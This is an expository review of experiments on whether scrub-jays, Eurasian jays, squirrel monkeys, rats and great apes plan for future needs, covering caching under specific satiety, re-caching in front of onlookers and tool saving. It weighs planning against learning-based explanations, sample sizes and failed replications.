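A 2005 study by Clayton, Dally, Gilbert and Dickinson tested whether scrub-jays also take later results into account when they hide food. The birds could hide peanuts and wax moth larvae, their favourite food, in a tray. The experimenters took the tray away and returned it about four hours later on half the trials and four days later on the rest. The peanuts were always intact. One group of birds found fresh larvae, another found that their larvae had disappeared, and a third found larvae soaked in detergent and bitter quinine.

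The birds that found fresh worms hid more worms than peanuts on the first seven of eight trials. The birds whose worms disappeared switched gradually to hiding peanuts. Those whose worms spoiled switched fastest, hiding fewer worms than peanuts after two trials and hardly any worms by the fourth. Yet when offered a choice of fresh food, they still ate worms almost exclusively.

This design separates a food's present value from its later value, because a fresh worm was delicious when the jay hid it and disgusting when the jay returned. It does not separate present need from future need, because Clayton and colleagues removed the birds' ordinary food before both caching and recovery, which left the jays hungry each time. A bird could learn that hidden worms go bad without considering whether its own appetite would change.

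Another experiment, by de Kort and colleagues, tested where jays hide food rather than which food they hide. As Brea and colleagues describe it, the jays could hide worms in tray A but not in tray B, which had a transparent cover. A day later they could search both trays. For four birds, the experimenter had moved the worms from A to B. After two such rounds, these birds preferred to hide food in B, while four others whose worms had stayed in A preferred A. The birds that preferred B could not have been repeating an earlier success at hiding food there, although they had found food in B and lost it from A. Again, the experiment did not require the birds' hunger to change between hiding and recovery.

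### Full of peanuts now, full of kibble later

In a 2007 experiment, Correia, Dickinson and Clayton changed scrub-jays' appetites instead of the food. They fed the birds either peanuts or kibble, then let them cache both. Before returning the caches, they fed the birds another meal, which differed between the two groups.

In the most important group, the birds ate one food before caching and the other before recovery. For example, a bird might eat peanuts before caching and kibble before recovery. It wanted kibble while hiding food, but would want peanuts by the time it could dig anything up. A comparison group ate the same food both times, so those birds preferred the same food at caching and at recovery.

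The comparison group was necessary because jays might change what they store for reasons unrelated to the later meal, such as tiring of a food over several days or losing interest in the trays. Those changes should appear in both groups. If only the birds that faced a change of appetite altered their choices, the later meal is the likely reason.

According to Thom and Clayton, the jays followed their present appetite on the first trial and hid fewer items of the food they had just eaten. On the second and third trials, the birds whose appetite would change before recovery switched to storing the food they would want then. Present appetite cannot explain the switch, because these birds had eaten the same food before caching on every trial.

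The first trial doesn't show a lack of foresight either, because the jays had no way of knowing that a meal of kibble would come before the tray. Even a person would have chosen food by present appetite, or guessed. The jays could learn about the second meal only by experiencing it, but in doing so they also learned what it was like to dig up each food afterwards.

### Did they come to prefer the food they would want?

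Suddendorf and Corballis did not accept that the jays had switched, because the birds never came to prefer storing the food that would become more desirable, according to Pennartz, Farisco and Evers (2019) in *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines*. Cheke and Clayton (2011), in *Eurasian jays overcome their current desires to anticipate two distinct future needs*, discuss this objection using separate counts for the two foods. On this reading, the jays whose appetite would change stored less of the food they had not eaten before caching, but no more of the food they had eaten.

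A made-up example shows why the separate counts matter. Suppose a jay that has eaten its fill of peanuts hides eight pieces of kibble and three peanuts on the first trial, then three of each on the second. It has hidden less kibble and no more peanuts, but the share of peanuts has risen from 27% to 50%. A graph of shares would therefore show a clear move towards the food the bird will want later, even though the bird has only lost a preference for kibble and has not acquired one for peanuts.

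If the counts followed this pattern, "switched" is too strong a word, but the result is still informative. Hiding less kibble makes sense for a bird that will soon be full of it, and the birds did so while they wanted kibble more than peanuts. However, this pattern lacks the other half of a good plan, which is storing extra peanuts despite having just eaten plenty of them. The shopper in the earlier example has to buy supper while full, and leaving some of their favourite snacks on the shelf would not feed them in the evening.

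A drop in kibble alone also fits a simple explanation based on past experience. On the first trial, the jays dug up kibble when they were already full of it. That may have disappointed them enough to hide less of it next time, much as bad worms put the other jays off hiding worms. This explanation doesn't require the birds to anticipate what they will want later.

### Two trays for two appetites

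Cheke and Clayton designed their experiment partly to meet these criticisms. They tested four Eurasian jays. Each bird first ate its fill of one food, then could hide two foods in two trays. Later it got one tray back after a meal of one food and the other tray after a meal of the other.

Suppose a jay has just eaten peanuts, so it now prefers kibble. It can store food in two trays, and will get tray A back after a meal of kibble and tray B back after another meal of peanuts. It should put peanuts in A and kibble in B, because those are the foods it will want when each tray returns. Its present appetite favours kibble in both. Tray A therefore tests whether the jay stores food for a future appetite that differs from its present one, while tray B tests whether it still stores kibble when it will want kibble later.

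This arrangement addresses an explanation that Correia's design leaves open. A bird that had only learned to store less kibble, or had become less interested in kibble over the week, would change what it put in both trays. To stock each tray correctly, the bird has to treat the same food differently in two places while equally hungry for it. Cheke and Clayton report that the jays distinguished the two future desires and provided for each appropriately, despite a conflicting current one. *Dimensions of corvid consciousness*, the 2025 review, also treats the result as evidence of planning against present motivation.

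This is the best of the jay studies as a test of appetite, but it used only four birds. If each bird had an even chance of favouring the right arrangement by luck, all four would do so one time in sixteen. Counting the items each bird hid gives more information than counting birds, but four birds from one laboratory are still weak evidence about Eurasian jays in general.

Researchers should also check independently how full the birds are. When Amodio and colleagues later prepared Eurasian jays for an experiment, they gave each bird 15 minutes with a bowl of powdered peanuts or macadamias, then offered whole nuts of both kinds. A bird went on to the experiment only if it took relatively more of the nut it had not just eaten. This is close to the check that the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis requires, but a jay that passes may still want some of the nut it has just eaten.

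### Remembering the act that led to the meal

In both satiety studies, the birds recovered food between caching sessions, so they could have learned as the mnemonic association hypothesis describes. A jay that enjoys a peanut and remembers hiding it may hide more peanuts next time simply because hiding that one led to a reward.

The explanation relies on memory to account for the delay between hiding a worm and recovering it. Clayton and colleagues doubt that recovering a worm could directly reward or punish hiding it, because the gap of four to 100 hours was far longer than any over which such learning is known to work. When they repeated the experiment with bad worms and a constant delay of two days, the birds still hid fewer worms after two trials.

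Amodio and colleagues point out that the mnemonic association hypothesis requires as much memory as planning does. In both cases the jay has to remember what it hid, where and when. The two explanations differ in when the bird uses that memory. A planning bird uses it while hiding food, to work out what it will find and want later. On the mnemonic association hypothesis, the bird uses it when recovering food, and only a changed inclination remains by the next caching session.

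Brea and colleagues wrote down a learning rule of this kind. Each food has a caching weight for each tray, *w*, between 0 and 1. When the bird recovers a fresh item, the weight for that food and tray rises by

Δ*w* = α × *p* × (1 − *w*)

where α is a learning rate and *p* is how much the bird wants to eat the food at that moment. An empty or spoiled store lowers the weight instead. When the bird next has a chance to hide food, its inclination depends on the weight and on its current hunger for the food.

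A calculation with invented numbers, which leaves out some details of the full model, illustrates what this does in Correia's experiment. A simulated jay is full of peanuts when it caches and full of kibble when it recovers its stores. Both weights start at 0.3, and α is 0.5. Hunger adds 0.06 to the bird's inclination to hide peanuts and 0.3 to its inclination to hide kibble. At recovery, *p* is 0.9 for peanuts and 0.1 for kibble, and the bird finds one item of each.

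| Caching session | Inclination to hide peanuts | Inclination to hide kibble |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Second | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Third | 0.85 | 0.67 |

After the first recovery, the weight for peanuts has risen by 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.7, or about 0.32, and the weight for kibble by less than 0.04. This is enough to overcome the bird's present appetite by the second session. The bird wants the peanuts when it finds them, and the resulting increase in weight affects its next choice, so it never has to predict that it will want them.

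The same rule also works with Cheke and Clayton's two trays, because each tray has its own weights. Recovering peanuts from tray A while full of kibble strengthens the habit of putting peanuts in A and does not affect the habits for tray B. So using two trays, the experiment's best control for present appetite, does not rule out this kind of learning.

The worked example does not fully match the disputed counts, because its jay changes preference by becoming more inclined to hide peanuts, whereas Suddendorf and Corballis objected that only the kibble count had changed. In the full model, hiding peanuts takes time away from hiding kibble, so a rise in one can cause a drop in the other. But a drop in kibble without any rise in peanuts would suggest that finding unwanted kibble weakened the habit of hiding it. The general hypothesis allows for this, but this formula for fresh food does not.

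The hypothesis can explain the later trials with bad or missing worms, the second and third sessions of Correia's experiment, and the corresponding sessions of Cheke and Clayton's, as Amodio and colleagues also conclude. It cannot explain any first session, because the birds had not yet recovered food and so had nothing to learn from, though present appetite explains Correia's first session well enough. The hypothesis alone also cannot explain the breakfast experiment, in which the jays succeeded on their only chance to hide food. Brea and colleagues had to add a rule for that result, which makes a bird more inclined to store a food in places where it has felt hungry for that food.

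Experimenters could separate learning from planning by applying outcome devaluation to an appetite the jays do not yet have. They would change the second meal after the birds had learned which food to store. Suppose this meal had always been kibble, eaten before the birds recovered their caches, so they had learned to store peanuts. The experimenters could remove the caching trays for several days and feed the birds peanuts every afternoon instead. When the trays were returned, a planning bird that had learned the new routine should store kibble at its first opportunity. A bird relying on what had worked before should keep storing peanuts until it had dug some up and found that it didn't want them.

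### Eating less to avoid thirst

Wanting one food is quite similar to wanting another, and jays hide food naturally. In 2006, Naqshbandi and Roberts instead tested squirrel monkeys and rats, using thirst. The animals were not thirsty when they chose between a larger and a smaller amount of food, but eating made them thirsty and there was no water in the cage. If they took the larger amount, they had to wait longer for the water to return.

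Two squirrel monkeys chose between one date and four. Their water came back after half an hour if they took one date and after three hours if they took four. The monkeys naturally preferred four dates, but over repeated trials they switched to taking one. Rats given a similar choice did not switch.

This experiment is closer to an ideal test than any of the jay experiments in two respects. First, thirst is a different drive from the appetite for dates, so the monkeys' desire for food could not substitute for a desire for water. Second, monkeys do not instinctively refuse food in order to get a drink, and their appetite at the time strongly favoured taking the food.

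The difficulty is again that the monkeys could have learned from what happened between the first choice and the successful ones. Every time a monkey took four dates, it waited longer for relief from thirst than when it took one. It could gradually have learned to choose the smaller helping without ever thinking about the thirst to come. It might even have come to dislike the sight of four dates, because eating so many had repeatedly led to a long spell of thirst.

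Conditioned dislike is another plausible explanation, since animals can learn to avoid a food that made them ill hours earlier. But rats learn such aversions particularly well, and the rats in this experiment did not change their choice. Perhaps thirst is not the kind of discomfort that causes them. Conditioned dislike would be easy to test for by offering the monkeys four dates when they could see that the water was still in the cage. A monkey that was avoiding thirst should take all four, while one that had learned to dislike large helpings should still take one.

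### What the rats and rhesus monkeys may have lacked

The rats' failure does not show that they could not anticipate thirst. To succeed, they had to anticipate it and also care about it enough to give up food straight away. Thom and Clayton note that rats and pigeons typically cannot tolerate delays beyond a few seconds when waiting would bring a larger reward. Psychologists often describe such impatience with a hyperbolic curve, on which a reward of size *A* after a delay *D* is worth

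*V* = *A* / (1 + *kD*)

at the moment of choice, where a larger *k* means greater impatience. If *k* were 1 per second, a reward ten seconds away would keep about 9% of its value. Half an hour away, it would keep less than 0.06%. A rat this impatient could know perfectly well that it would soon be thirsty and still take the extra food. The same curve cannot excuse every failure, because nobody knows whether animals discount the relief of thirst as steeply as they discount food. It does mean that a test of foresight can turn into a test of self-control.

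*Tests of planning and the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis in rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta)* (Paxton and Hampton, 2009) reports that rhesus monkeys did not act to relieve a later thirst. *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?*, the 2024 review, lists squirrel monkeys as succeeding and rats and rhesus macaques as apparently failing, and mentions criticisms and failed replications. The rhesus result makes it harder to treat squirrel monkeys as representative of monkeys, but it does not refute the squirrel monkey result. That result comes from two animals, however, which is a very small sample for crediting even their own species with foresight.

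Small samples make failures as hard to interpret as successes. Brea and colleagues simulated caching experiments in which the birds had the learning abilities built into their model. With as many simulated birds as in the real studies, only about half of the simulated experiments reproduced the main statistical results. With ten times as many birds, 85–90% of the most important tests did so. Brea and colleagues suggest that the failure to repeat the breakfast result in Canada jays may have come from testing only six birds. Their calculation concerns food-storing birds, but the problem is at least as great in studies of only a few monkeys.

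### How repeated trials weaken the case for foresight

The animals in these experiments learned about their future state by making the choice and experiencing the outcome, which raises the same problem as the earlier example of the dry room. Each repetition helps both an animal that can plan and one that cannot, and by the time they consistently choose correctly, the two may behave identically.

How quickly an animal changes its behaviour is only weak evidence of whether it is planning. A habit can also form quickly, as it did in the made-up jay in the table above, which switched after a single recovery. Group averages can also make sudden changes look gradual. If one bird switches on the second trial, another on the third and another on the fifth, the average climbs steadily even though each bird switched suddenly. Records of each animal's choices on each trial would help more, and Brea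 and colleagues ask experimenters to publish them.

A better design would let the animals learn about the future state before they could do anything about it, as Raby's jays did with the two rooms. For instance, jays could eat peanuts every morning and kibble every afternoon for a week, with no chance to hide anything. They would then get one chance to store both foods after the morning meal, for recovery after the afternoon meal. Storing peanuts would go against their present appetite and would not repeat any act the experiment had rewarded. The experiment would still have to rule out the compensatory explanation, because the birds would have lacked peanuts in the place where they ate kibble. Varying where the birds ate could address that.

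No study below shows animals succeeding on an untrained first choice when their future need clearly differed from their present one. The fourth column gives the experience the animals had before they succeeded. For each failure, the last column gives an explanation other than a lack of foresight.

| Study | Animals | Present and future need | Trials before success | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
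| Clayton, Dally, Gilbert and Dickinson (2005), spoiled worms | Three groups of western scrub-jays | Hungry both times; only the food's later quality differed | Two | On recovery, birds recall hiding the worms and learn not to repeat it |
| Correia, Dickinson and Clayton (2007) | Two groups of western scrub-jays | Full of one food at caching; in one group, full of the other at recovery | One | Learning at recovery; perhaps only a drop in the unwanted food |
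| Cheke and Clayton | Four Eurasian jays | Full of one food at caching; a different appetite for each tray at recovery | One round of recoveries | Separate learning for each tray and food |
| Naqshbandi and Roberts (2006) | Two squirrel monkeys | Not thirsty when choosing food; thirsty after eating | Repeated trials, with a gradual reversal | Learning from earlier relief, or a dislike of the larger helping |
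| Naqshbandi and Roberts (2006) | Rats | Not thirsty when choosing food; thirsty after eating | No success | Too impatient to give up food |
| Paxton and Hampton | Rhesus monkeys | Not thirsty at the time of choice; thirsty later | No success | Present food may have outweighed later thirst |

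## Why do scrub-jays move food that another bird saw them hide?

The jays in the satiety experiments could learn from what they dug up, so their later choices are hard to interpret. Another scrub-jay habit avoids much of this problem. On the campus of the University of California, Davis, Nicola Clayton watched wild jays hide scraps of people's sandwiches while other jays were nearby. Clayton and colleagues recount that a jay would often fly to a perch, wait until the others had left, then dig up the food and hide it somewhere else, which researchers call re-caching.

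Scrub-jays steal from each other, and a jay that sees another hide food can remember the place and return later to take the food. Moving the food to a new place, called re-caching, therefore probably protects it, but it could do so whether or not the jay that hid the food is thinking about theft.

### Birds that had stolen and birds that had not

In 2001, Nathan Emery and Clayton tested 21 hand-raised scrub-jays in three groups of seven. All the birds had plenty of practice at hiding and recovering food, but an earlier experiment had given each group different experience with food that other jays had hidden. The first group had watched another jay hide food and had then stolen it. The second had watched but never had the chance to steal. The third had stolen food after hearing, but not seeing, another jay hide it.

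Each bird went without food overnight, then had 15 minutes with a bowl of 50 wax worms and a sand-filled tray to hide them in. A jay in the next cage either had a clear view or had its view blocked by a towel. Three hours later, with no other bird watching, the storer got its tray back for ten minutes, along with an unfamiliar tray. It could eat the worms it found or re-cache them (hide them again). The table shows the average number of worms the birds re-cached per trial and, in brackets, the average share of recovered worms that they re-cached.

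| Earlier experience | Where tested | Re-cached after being watched | Re-cached after hiding in private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had watched and stolen | Davis | 2.19 (44%) | 0.57 (6%) |
| Had watched and stolen (same birds) | Cambridge | 2.74 (28%) | 0.36 (8%) |
| Had stolen without watching | Cambridge | 2.09 (44%) | 0.62 (9%) |
| Had watched without stealing | Cambridge | 0.69 (10%) | 0.29 (6%) |

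The birds that had stolen food re-cached at least three times as many worms after being watched as after caching in private, mostly in new places. The birds that had only watched others cache re-cached very little in either condition.

Emery and Clayton compared watched and private trials within each group but did not test the groups against each other. An effect can be significant in one group and not in another even if the groups don't differ. The published averages suggest a difference between the groups that is fairly clear for groups of seven. After being watched, the birds that had only stolen re-cached 34 percentage points more of their worms than the birds that had only watched, with a standard error of about 10 points.

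Emery and Clayton tested whether being watched in the morning simply unsettled the jays and made them inclined to hide things for the rest of the day. They had the birds that had both watched and stolen fill two trays in quick succession, one in view of another jay and one in private. When the birds got both trays back three hours later, they re-cached an average of 2 worms from the watched tray and 0.14 from the private one, so whatever they retained from the morning concerned a particular tray.

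### Which bird was watching

Dally, Emery and Clayton extended this work in 2006. *Corvid Re-Caching without ‘Theory of Mind’* (Van der Vaart, Verbrugge and Hemelrijk, 2012) describes one part of their study, in which jays hid food in front of a dominant bird, in front of a subordinate one, or in private. The jays had one tray close to the neighbouring cage and one further away, and those with an audience preferred the far tray. Later, when they were alone, the jays re-cached a larger share of their worms if a dominant bird had watched them than if a subordinate bird or no bird had. Rank matters because high-ranking scrub-jays often steal from lower-ranking ones, while low-ranking jays never steal from their superiors, according to the journalist Emily Sohn.

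In another part of the study, an onlooker came back while each storer was recovering its food. The storers mainly moved food out of the tray that this particular onlooker had seen them fill. Science News' *Jay Watch* reports that they used elaborate ruses to hide the food again when the original onlooker was present.

According to *Memory for what, where, when and who in nonhuman animals*, a commentary on the study, Dally and colleagues did not think this behaviour required a humanlike theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states to others, even though it looks like keeping track of what another bird knows. They thought the jays might be reasoning about future risk, or might have inborn predispositions combined with specialised ways of learning.

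### A future theft instead of a future appetite

Re-caching guards against something another bird may do, whereas in the satiety experiments the jay's own appetite was going to change. In the re-caching experiments, as in the one with spoiled worms, the jays were hungry at both stages, so present hunger could have been their reason for protecting the food. A hungry person who hides a sandwich from a flatmate has to foresee a theft, but doesn't have to foresee being hungry later.

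Re-caching could therefore involve real foresight without contradicting the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis. Clayton and colleagues use it mainly against the broader claim that animals cannot contemplate the future at all. Their argument has five steps:

1. The jays always recovered their food in private, so any difference in what they did must come from what happened when they hid it.
2. Jays that had never stolen hardly re-cached, so re-caching is not innate.
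3. No jay had the chance to dig up food it had re-cached during the experiment, so reward cannot have taught it to re-cache there.
4. The jays moved food to places the onlooker did not know about, which is what would prevent a theft.
5. The jays therefore expected a theft, and they used their own experience as thieves to predict what the other bird might do.

The design supports the first step well, and the pattern of hiding places supports the fourth. The conclusion depends on how thoroughly the experiment rules out instinct and learning, and on whether some other effect of being watched could cause the same behaviour.

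### Instinct and learned cues

A jay could inherit a tendency to move food that it hid while another bird was watching. Theft favours the evolution of defences, and Clayton and colleagues describe an evolutionary arms race between birds that hide food and birds that steal it. The inexperienced jays' behaviour counts against a tendency that is active in every bird from the start, but it doesn't rule out an inherited response that appears only after a bird has stolen. That trigger would be useful because a successful theft is good evidence that there are thieves around and that stealing works.

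Recording when young jays begin to re-cache would not easily distinguish this kind of response from foresight, since both would appear after the first theft. A better test would give experienced thieves an unfamiliar way to protect food, such as sliding a lid over a tray, which jays can't have evolved a tendency to do. They would need to learn how the lid worked in a setting unrelated to theft, and only their first choice after being watched would be informative.

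The other familiar explanation is that jays learn to re-cache when another bird has watched them. *After 150 years of watching*, a 2022 paper, attributes this view to Derek Penn and Daniel Povinelli and points out that it relies on the same experience as the perspective-taking explanation. Both sides agree that being a thief changes the bird, but they disagree about what the bird gains from it.

The jays that had never stolen are a problem for a simple version of the learning account, because they had as much practice at hiding and recovering food as the others but had not learned to re-cache. Stealing does not reward a bird for moving its own food either, so anyone who favours a learned rule has to explain how taking another bird's worms could teach it. Emery and Clayton (2008), in *Imaginative scrub-jays, causal rooks, and a liberal application of Occam's aftershave*, argue that the simplest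 explanation of the scrub-jay results conflicts with the claim that animals never represent things they cannot observe.

Van der Vaart and colleagues object more generally that supporters of learned rules need a new rule for almost every result. Some of these rules would also be hard to learn. To discover that food hidden near an onlooker needs moving, a jay would have to remember how far each hiding place had been from the other bird and relate that distance to later losses. In a small aviary, distance would probably make little difference to the losses.

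### A stressed bird with a muddled memory

Van der Vaart and colleagues therefore looked for a single mechanism that could produce all these results without foresight or a long list of rules. They simulated a "virtual bird" that re-caches food because of stress and faulty memory. Only one of its rules, a preference for hiding food away from other birds, comes from earlier learning.

The virtual bird becomes stressed when another bird watches it hide food, and stress makes it cache more. It sometimes digs up a worm it has just buried and buries it again elsewhere. Hours later, it remembers all these places, including the ones it emptied, so it searches some empty holes, treats the missing worms as lost and becomes stressed again. This stress makes it re-cache the worms it does find, even though it no longer remembers that another bird was watching.

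At recovery, the model calculates a risk for each tray:

risk = *F* / (*F* + *S*)

*F* is the combined strength of the bird's memories of failed searches there, and *S* is the combined strength of its memories of successful ones. Recent and repeated experiences count for more. If the risk is above 0.6 when the bird finds a worm, it hides the worm again.

Suppose that all memories are equally strong and that a watched bird hid five worms, then moved each one once. It remembers ten places, five of them empty. If it searches all five empty places before finding its third worm, the risk is 5/8, or 0.625, and it re-caches that worm. A bird that hid five worms in private and left them alone remembers only places that contain food, so it rarely fails to find a worm and has little reason to re-cache.

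The simulated birds behaved much like the real ones. They re-cached more after being watched, more from a watched tray than from a private one, and more when the onlooker was dominant than when it was subordinate. They also re-cached a larger share from the tray nearer the onlooker. They had put fewer worms in that tray, so more of their searches there failed.

This shows that these patterns can arise without foresight, but it is weak evidence that real jays work this way. Van der Vaart and colleagues chose several of the model's numbers to fit the jays' results, although they report that the patterns did not depend much on the exact values of the three main parameters. Emery and Clayton's data also give little sign of a muddled memory. At Davis, birds needed an average of 2.2 looks to find their first worm when they had been watched hiding food, and 3.2 when they had hidden it in private.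 In Cambridge the averages were 3.1 and 1.5. The two differences go in opposite directions, and neither was significant. However, this measure covers only the search for the first worm, so it could miss later confusion.

The model needs an extra assumption to explain why only thieves re-cached. Van der Vaart and colleagues suggest that a jay in the next cage is not normally threatening, because it cannot reach the food. But birds that have stolen have learned that trays can move between cages, so they may find an onlooker stressful. This explanation is quite close to saying that they expect a theft.

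### Testing whether stress makes jays hide more

The model makes four testable predictions. Jays that re-cache a lot at recovery should already have moved food around while hiding it. They should start re-caching only after some failed searches. They should re-cache a larger share from emptier trays. Any source of stress should make them re-cache more, even if no other bird is involved.

Thom and Clayton (2013), in *Re-caching by Western Scrub-Jays (Aphelocoma californica) Cannot Be Attributed to Stress*, tested the prediction about stress from any source. They gave eight scrub-jays 20 peanuts each to hide, then secretly removed everything the birds had hidden in the tray, about 14 peanuts on average. About half an hour later, they returned the emptied tray, along with a new tray and 40 more peanuts. On another trial, the birds got back a tray they had never had any food to hide in, so finding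 it empty should not have surprised them.

The jays did not hide more peanuts after the theft than in the comparison condition (p = 0.73). They had apparently noticed the loss, because they put a smaller share of the new peanuts in the robbed tray than in the comparison tray (p = 0.007). A total loss should be more stressful than a few failed searches caused by faulty memory, so the lack of an increase in hiding is a serious problem for the model.

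The experiment did not quite test re-caching directly, because the birds were hiding fresh peanuts and had none of their old ones left to move. Thom and Clayton reply that the model treats caching and re-caching as products of the same drive. A defender of the model could give them separate drives, but the model would then lose some of the simplicity that made it attractive. Researchers could settle this by removing half of a jay's hidden food and seeing whether it moved the rest.

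Thom and Clayton's other experiment is harder for the model to explain. The same eight jays hid peanut halves in one tray during two sessions, one with another bird watching and one in private. Marks on the peanuts showed which session each came from. When the jays were later alone with this tray and a new one, they retrieved a larger share of the watched peanuts than of the private ones for re-caching, and re-cached more of them. The model calculates risk for a whole tray, so it doesn't explain why the jays would single out these peanuts from others beside them.

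Thom and Clayton used one-tailed tests because they expected the direction of the effect from earlier work. Two-tailed tests would give p-values of about 0.06 for the share retrieved and 0.02 for the number re-cached. The evidence that the jays selected watched peanuts is therefore moderate, but it agrees with the earlier two-tray result. It also makes the stress model look weak, although Thom and Clayton did not count how often the birds moved food while first hiding it, and such movements are crucial to the model's explanation. These results do not show whether the jays were anticipating a theft or following an inherited or learned rule to move whatever they had hidden when another bird was present.

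### Failed replications in Eurasian jays

Researchers have also reported that Eurasian jays protect food from onlookers. Legg and Clayton (2014), in *Eurasian jays (Garrulus glandarius) conceal caches from onlookers*, found that when another bird was watching, jays put a larger share of their food behind an opaque barrier instead of a transparent one. *Current desires of conspecific observers affect cache-protection strategies in California scrub-jays*, a 2017 study that also included Eurasian jays, found that jays preferred to hide the kind of food the onlooker had just eaten its fill of, which it was therefore less likely to steal.

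Amodio, Farrar and colleagues (2021) ran five experiments in the same laboratory, with some of the same birds, and could not reproduce either effect (*Little evidence that Eurasian jays protect their caches by responding to cues*). One experiment repeated Legg and Clayton's procedure exactly. In it, the typical jay put 50% of its food behind the opaque barrier when watched and 44% when alone, which was not a significant difference. Only seven of the nine birds hid enough food for this comparison.

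Amodio and colleagues think the original studies may have overestimated the effects, because small samples and a preference for publishing positive results tend to inflate them. But their own samples were just as small. Their birds were also about five years older, and may have learned not to bother protecting their food after years of experiments in which nobody stole it. *The elusive perspective of a food thief* (Zeiträg and Jacobs, 2021), a commentary on the study, opens by stating flatly that Eurasian jays fail to take account of other jays' views and desires. Amodio and colleagues are more careful, and say only that they failed to elicit the behaviour in their own birds.

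These failures weaken the general case that jays protect food by keeping track of what others see and want. They are only indirect evidence about re-caching, because Amodio and colleagues analysed what the jays hid and where, not whether they later moved the food. Legg and Clayton saw too little re-caching to analyse, since only two of their birds re-cached food in new places.

Re-caching in scrub-jays has a better record of replication. Experiments found it at Davis and Cambridge in 2001, again in 2006, and in Thom and Clayton's study. The exception is *Difficulties when using video playback to investigate social cognition in California scrub-jays* (2018), in which a video of another jay had no effect on caching or re-caching. Jays may simply not treat a bird on a screen as a potential thief. A more important weakness is that no independent laboratory has yet confirmed the result, since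 Clayton took part in all the successful experiments.

Recent reviews haven't settled how to interpret this behavior. *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* (2025) repeats the idea that a jay learns to expect theft by stealing food itself. Miller, Claisse and colleagues (2026), in *Development of cognition in corvids*, credit jays with predicting the future but call for more research on how early abilities lead to caching strategies. Clayton is a co-author of both reviews. Davies, Garcia-Pelegrin and Clayton (2024), in *Eurasian jays (Garrulus glandarius) show episodic-like memory through the incidental encoding*, mention evidence that Eurasian jays protect their caches flexibly but add that later work did not replicate it.

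### Would a jay protect the food it will want later?

A jay may guard its food without foreseeing that it will be hungry. It may want the food now, or have an urge to store things that is partly separate from its appetite. Emery and Clayton's birds could eat worms for up to ten minutes while they were re-caching, and nobody checked whether they still wanted more when they hid the rest. Even if they were full, the experiment would not show that they re-cached because they expected to be hungry later.

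A better test would combine re-caching with specific satiety. Jays that had already stolen food could first learn, with no food to hide, that a meal of kibble always comes before their afternoon visit to a particular room. Later, the experimenters would let them hide peanuts and kibble in that room in front of another jay, then feed them peanuts until they refused more. Each bird would then have a few minutes alone with its stores, long enough to move only some of the food before the kibble meal and the afternoon visit.

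Both foods would be equally at risk of theft, but the bird would want kibble now and peanuts in the afternoon. A jay following a rule to move any food that another bird saw it hide would have no reason to favour the peanuts, and its present appetite would lead it to move the kibble instead. If jays mostly moved the peanuts on their first attempt, that would be good evidence that they were protecting food for an appetite they did not yet have.

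## Do apes choose and keep tools for later use?

The jay experiments all rely on jays' natural habit of hiding food. Great apes don't hoard, so an ape that puts something aside for later is less likely to be following an instinct. In *Apes save tools for future use* (2006), Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call tested whether bonobos and orangutans would keep a tool that they could not use yet.

### A tool for the next morning

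Researchers trained five bonobos and five orangutans to get food from an apparatus with a tool, according to Scientific American. Science News' *Mental Leap* describes the tool as a thin plastic pipe that fitted into a slot and released grapes, and says three apes of each species took the main test. In the test room, an ape found two suitable tools and six unsuitable ones, but a Plexiglas panel blocked the apparatus holding the grapes. *Apes Produce Tools for Future Use* (Bräuer and Call, 2015) reports that after five minutes the ape went to a waiting room and the experimenters removed any tools it had left behind. An hour later the ape could return, and the panel no longer blocked the apparatus. It could get the grapes only if it had taken a suitable tool to the waiting room and brought it back.

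On average, the apes did this in 7 of 16 trials. One orangutan succeeded in 15, and the least successful ape in two. An ape that always took one object at random and always brought it back would have succeeded about four times. This baseline is rough, because the apes could take several objects or none. It suggests that the typical ape did somewhat better than chance but was far from reliable.

The best orangutan and the best bonobo then had to keep the tool overnight, for 14 hours. They brought back a suitable one about half the time, still more often than chance would predict. In a third experiment the apes chose their tools when they could not see the apparatus, and again succeeded, so the sight of the grapes cannot have prompted them to pick up the pipe.

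Mulcahy and Call concluded that the precursors of planning evolved more than 14 million years ago, before the orangutan's ancestors split from those of the other great apes. This assumes that keeping tools for later use is a form of planning, and that bonobos and orangutans inherited the ability from a common ancestor rather than developing it separately.

### Paying apes to bring the tool back

The same tools worked on every trial, so the apes could simply have learned that having the pipe leads to grapes. The psychologist Daniel Povinelli raised this objection in Science News, pointing out that the apes had used the pipe in training but had no experience with the other objects. Most of the apes did not bring the pipe back consistently until about halfway through the experiment, which is what he would expect if they were learning an association.

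Mulcahy and Call had tried to rule out the possibility that the reward alone had taught the apes to carry the tool. In a control experiment, they gave other apes grapes for returning with the right tool, but no chance to use it. If the reward alone were enough, these apes should have learned to carry the tool too. They did worse than the first group, and Mulcahy and Call inferred that the first group had been preparing for the task.

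Thomas Suddendorf objected that the control used four new apes instead of the ones that had succeeded earlier, as Suddendorf and Corballis explain. Two of the four never brought the tool back, so they never received the reward, and their results cannot show what effect it would have had. The other two did exactly as well as two of the apes in the first experiment. The control group's lower average is therefore weak evidence against learning. Mulcahy and Call could have avoided the problem by retesting the successful apes under the control conditions.

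In a commentary published alongside the study, Suddendorf called the result "the most extensive foresight yet in nonhuman primates".

### The hose and the fruit

Mathias Osvath and Helena Osvath published four further experiments in 2008, with two chimpanzees and one orangutan. The apes chose one object from a tray and could use it only later, in another place. The useful object was a hose, which they needed to get a fruit drink. The first experiment showed that they would choose the hose, keep it and use it. In *Great apes can defer exchange*, Osvath and Persson (2013) give results for two of the three animals, the chimpanzee Maria-Magdalena and the orangutan Naong. Both completed the whole sequence far more often than chance would predict (p < 0.001).

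In the second experiment, the tray also held the apes' favourite fruit. Live Science's *Like Humans, Other Apes Plan Ahead* reports that they took the hose more often than the fruit. This takes considerable patience. On the hyperbolic curve described earlier, an ape that prefers the hose must value the later drink at more than 1 + *kD* times the fruit on the tray. If the drink were worth ten times as much and an hour away, *k* could be no higher than 0.15 per minute, which is 400 times less impatient than the animal in the earlier example. (The tenfold difference is invented.)

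The third experiment tested whether the hose had become attractive in itself. If so, an ape that already had one should still have wanted another. Bräuer and Call report that the apes valued several identical tools no more than one when one was enough.

In the fourth experiment, the apes had never seen any of the objects before. One would do the same job as the hose, and the others were things like a toy car, a teddy bear or an old wristwatch. The apes chose the working tool more often and later used it properly. They had never been rewarded for using that object, so a simple association between object and reward cannot explain the choice, though they might have been responding to its resemblance to the hose.

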